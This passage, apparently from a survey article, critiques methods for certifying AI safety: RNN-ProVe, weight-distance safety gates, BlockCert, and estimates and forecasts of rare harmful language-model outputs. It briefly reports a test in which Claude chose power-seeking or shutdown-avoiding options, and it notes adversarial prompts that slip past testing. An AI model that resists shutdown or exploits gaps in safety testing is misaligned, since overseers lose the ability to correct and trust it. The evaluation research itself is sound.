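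*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) addresses this with a tool called RNN-ProVe. The tool uses hidden states recorded during the policy's training to train a classifier that recognises realistic ones. It then draws hidden states uniformly, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many of these make the policy choose a forbidden action, such as moving into an obstacle.

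On a 4 × 4 grid, a much slower exact method found violations in 1.44 per cent of realistic hidden states. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42 per cent, while testing random hidden states without the classifier gave 23.87 per cent. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method had not finished after 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe took about 0.02 seconds and estimated 0.79 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.61 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence.

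The margin includes the classifier's error rate on held-out data, which was 1.64 per cent. The rest allows for sampling error in that rate and in the count of violations. Drawing a million hidden states instead of 100,000 reduced the margin from 4.7 to 2.61 points, but no number of samples could bring it below 1.64 with the same classifier.

Even 2.61 points may be too small. Marzari and Marchesini add the classifier's error rate to the margin, although the classifier accepted only about 13 per cent of the hidden states drawn. If it wrongly rejected 1.64 per cent of the states drawn, and all of those were violations, the true share of violations among realistic states would be about 12 per cent. The error rate was also measured on held-out training data, whereas RNN-ProVe applies the classifier to uniformly drawn states, where it may make more mistakes. The method also counts every realistic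 hidden state equally, however rarely it occurs, so 0.79 per cent is not an estimate of how often the policy will choose a forbidden action in use.

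## What have estimated constants certified about language models?

The provable Lipschitz constants for language models are too large to certify much, so published guarantees use estimated constants or bound something else, such as the probability of a harmful answer.

### How far can the weights safely move?

Developers often change a language model after its first safety tests, for example by fine-tuning it, and any change could make it unsafe. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* proposes a rule for accepting some changes without a new test. It applies the certified radius m/L to the weights, so if a model passes its safety test with margin m, any model whose weights are less than m/L away must pass too. For one small robot controller, measuring the distance took 0.01 milliseconds, while the full test took 410 milliseconds.

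An alternative to the distance rule is to train a classifier to spot unsafe changes. In the companion theory paper, Scrivens proves that when safe and unsafe changes look alike, a classifier with few false accepts must reject most safe changes. In one example, a classifier limited to one expected false accept in a million steps can accept at most 87 safe changes on average, compared with about 500,000 for the distance rule.

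This comparison assumes a valid L and very small changes. For a controller with 240 weights, the certified radius was 0.0073, while the changes used to test the classifiers were typically about 0.155 long. The distance rule accepts fewer than one in a million changes of that size, but it accepted all 500 proposed changes after Scrivens made them 30 times smaller.

The controllers steer a simulated robot around obstacles, and the margin is the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle over a fixed list of trips. Scrivens calculated L in two ways:

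| Weights | Sampled L | Analytical L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 7 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560 | 60 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 309 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 769 |

For the largest controller, the sampled constant gives a radius of 0.024 and the analytical one gives 0.00003. The sampled constants hardly change with controller size, but they come from 200 random directions and 20 changes to single weights, so they don't show that the true constants stay small. For a linear function of 17,408 weights, the slope along the steepest of 200 random directions is typically only about 1/45 of the maximum slope, so a safety factor of 2.5 would not be enough.

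Scrivens calls the guarantee "unconditional" when it uses the analytical constants. The appendix derives these constants from an equation for how the original controller's path responds to each weight. That equation gives the slope at the original weights. A bound for the whole ball also needs a limit on how fast the slope changes, which the appendix doesn't provide.

All the random changes Scrivens tried inside the certified balls were safe, but random changes rarely point in the steepest direction. A harder test used a simulated robot arm with obstacles, where each proposed change followed the gradient of the reward. The method built a ball from a sampled constant and a safety factor of 2.5, improved the controller inside it, then built a new ball around the result. With one of five random seeds, 6 of 400 checks accepted an unsafe controller. This could not have happened if the constant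 was valid and the margin was correct, so at least one of them was wrong.

The GPT-2 test also casts doubt on its estimated constant. A margin of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168 give a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of adjustable weights. Eight of 100 random changes outside the capped ball were unsafe. If any of the eight were within the radius of 97, the estimate is too low for the larger ball, and only the cap prevented a false certificate.

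### Fine-tuning a model with 7.6 billion weights

The largest test of the rule used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. Scrivens fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 1.26 million. If a training step stayed within 0.011 of the last checkpoint, the program accepted it without a safety test. Otherwise, the program tested the model on ten adversarial prompts and, if the model passed, made it the new checkpoint.

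The distance rule accepted 158 of the 200 steps. The other 42 needed the test, and all passed. The weights moved 2.58 in total, or 234 times the certified radius, so safety over the whole run depended on the tests at the checkpoints.

As in the GPT-2 test, Scrivens estimated the constants from small trial changes and multiplied them by five, so the guarantee is conditional. The paper says so and calls computing proved constants at this scale "the key open problem".

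The margin may be a bigger problem than the constants. Scrivens set it to 1.0, which seems to be the share of the ten prompts that the model handled safely. In a second run with 50 prompts, the final model scored 0.98, or 49 out of 50, and counted as unsafe. If the margin is measured on this score, a model that scores 1.0 is at most 0.02 away from failing. With the same constants, a margin of 0.02 gives a radius of about 0.0002 instead of 0.011. A share of prompts also changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

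In the second run, the 50-prompt test rejected 20 of 49 checkpoints. The distance rule accepted 151 of the 200 steps, almost as many as in the first run. The acceptance rate barely changed because the rule depends only on distance, so it doesn't support Scrivens's conclusion that the rule works with any safety test. The second run also suggests that ten prompts were too few to detect unsafe checkpoints.

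It is also unclear how the second run could end with an unsafe model. Either the distance rule accepted one, or training continued from a checkpoint that had failed the test.

Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial testing as a limitation. Random probes of 1.26 million weights would almost certainly miss the direction an attacker would choose.

In the theory paper, Scrivens derives a formula that could replace the estimates. It calculates a transformer's constants under LoRA from the norms of the weight matrices and the worst-case slope of layer normalization. For a model of Qwen's size, the formula gives a constant of 94 per layer and a radius of 0.00011, enough for about two steps of fine-tuning.

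However, this radius leaves out a factor that the derivation includes: how much the later layers can amplify a change in an earlier one. The published radii match 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by the constant per layer, with no allowance for amplification. If each later layer doubled the effect, a change in the first of 28 layers would grow by a factor of 134 million.

### What does the computer-checked proof in BlockCert cover?

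*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) includes this amplification in a theorem checked by computer in the Lean proof language. The aim is to replace each block of a transformer with an explicit copy that researchers can inspect and edit, and then bound how far the rebuilt model can differ from the original.

Suppose the copy of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every input, and both have Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. An error in one block can grow by at most the product of the constants of the later blocks. Adding up the errors from N blocks gives

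difference in final output ≤ Σ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_N.

Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from these two assumptions. It has not checked that a real language model satisfies them.

Andric measured the errors εᵢ on prompts. The main test set for TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights, had ten prompts totaling 251 tokens. The theorem requires an error limit that holds for every input, and the largest error on 251 tokens is only a lower bound on that limit. Andric acknowledges that the certificates don't extend to unseen inputs.

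The constants Lᵢ are also assumed, although Andric calculated upper bounds for them. For five of the 22 blocks, the bounds are between 160,000 and 600,000, and part of each calculation holds only within a ball of radius 1. If every block had the lowest of these bounds as its constant, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 10¹⁰⁶ by the end, whereas the largest difference Andric measured was 2.13.

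The theorem gives a useful bound if every constant is at most 1, because the errors then simply add up. One of Andric's experiments suggests that TinyLlama doesn't meet this condition. Scaling down part of one block made the model refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none. The edit changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final output by up to 42.23, so the later blocks amplified the change about tenfold.

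The copies in these experiments also use the original weights, so the errors come only from differences in how two programs do the same arithmetic. The rebuilt TinyLlama predicted text almost exactly as well as the original, which shows that the software works, but a simplified copy might behave differently. The measurements are easy to check because the certificates include cryptographic fingerprints of the files, and anyone can rerun the tests on those files.

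### How likely is a harmful answer?

A language model usually picks each token at random, so the same prompt can get many safe answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

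Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests that got only safe answers would also appear to have got at least one harmful answer.

Plain sampling with the Clopper-Pearson interval can bound the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt. But harmful answers are often so rare that none appears in the sample, and the lower bound is then zero, a bound that holds for any model.

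Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get a better lower bound by searching for harmful answers instead of waiting for them. All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token. The model assigns a probability to every branch, so multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. The search works like this:

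1. Take 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and find the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two groups.
2. Score each unfinished answer by its probability and by how closely its activations match the harmful direction.
3. Extend the answer with the highest score by its most likely next tokens, for example the top 20.
4. If an extended answer is already harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
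5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The total is a sound lower bound and needs no confidence level, because it adds up the exact probabilities of separate harmful answers. If the harmful direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower but still valid.

The table shows the results for random sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens:

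| Request | Model | Lower bound from search | Upper bound from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Software for hacking Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |
| The same ingredients, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.4% |

Plain sampling gave a lower bound of zero every time. For the bomb request, if the true probability of a harmful answer were equal to the nonzero lower bound, plain sampling would need about 2.5 million answers on average to find one.

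The bounds are still at least five orders of magnitude apart. A lower bound can prove that harmful answers are possible, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which the search does not improve. The upper bounds are high mainly because 1,000 tokens amount to only 11 to 69 complete answers. With 10,000 harmless answers, the upper bound would fall to about 0.04 per cent.

The proof also assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever text follows it. This is true for the lists of forbidden words that Nazeri and colleagues used in three of the four tests, but a judge that evaluates meaning might no longer classify an answer as harmful if it ended in a warning or a refusal. Their published pseudocode also fails to remove a harmful answer after counting it in the second half of the search, so a program that followed it literally could count the same answer twice.

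Each bound covers only one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They estimate that probability by importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model steered towards harmful ones. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Unlike the tree search, this method gives an estimate rather than a bound, and it can miss harmful answers that the steered model rarely produces.

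### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how dangerous the worst deployment prompts will be. The method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. p is informative even when every sampled answer is safe.

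They convert p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter. The forecast probability is therefore 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3 per cent, for the worst in a million.

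This method extrapolates only to a stated number of prompts, and anyone with that many prompts can check the forecast. CLEVER instead tries to estimate the endpoint of a distribution.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

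The forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts, and about 20 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of more than 200 on average. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error in a nearly identical setting was a factor of 16, so the other 14 per cent were probably wrong by a factor of several hundred.

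The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time. Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones, and the method gives no confidence level or upper limit to guard against them. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

The forecasts were more accurate for a different kind of test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The prompts in this test were system prompts, which tell the model what role to play. The predicted probability of choosing the bad option was off by only 0.05 on average, but choosing between two options is very different from how a model acts in practice.

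In another test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In some cases, the larger set contained a prompt that produced such an answer more than half the time, while the small set had none. The forecast predicted 75 per cent of these cases.

In all these tests, the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, or changes in how people use it. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas real deployments may be a million times larger.

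### Have the forecasts held up?

Later tests have given conflicting results. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their own estimates of harm and reported accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new requests. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. That study used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

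They trace the errors to three causes. First, the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample, and the usual way of placing them on the line tends to make the forecast too high. This upward bias may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk less than half the time. Second, the tail of the distribution may curve, which can push the forecast either way. Third, the deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

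The last cause doesn't require any change in the distribution. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that works on the model. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a deployment of a million prompts will include about ten. If the test set misses them, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prompts, just as an estimate from sampled points can miss a narrow spike between them. Such rare prompts may also explain why the tests disagree, since real conversations are probably more varied than a benchmark of harmful requests.

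Other researchers are trying to measure the tail more directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works through increasingly severe levels, as in multilevel splitting, to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events and suggests using its results as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. More accurate inputs would reduce the noise in the fitted line, but they could not reveal a kind of prompt missing from the test set.

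Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A safeguard prevents training from improving the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In two artificial tests, this method cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was a factor of about 3. Randomized smoothing also changes the system to make it easier to certify, but it comes with a proof. Here, the evidence that the line stays straight comes from held-out prompts, and a deployment may include kinds of prompt missing from those too.
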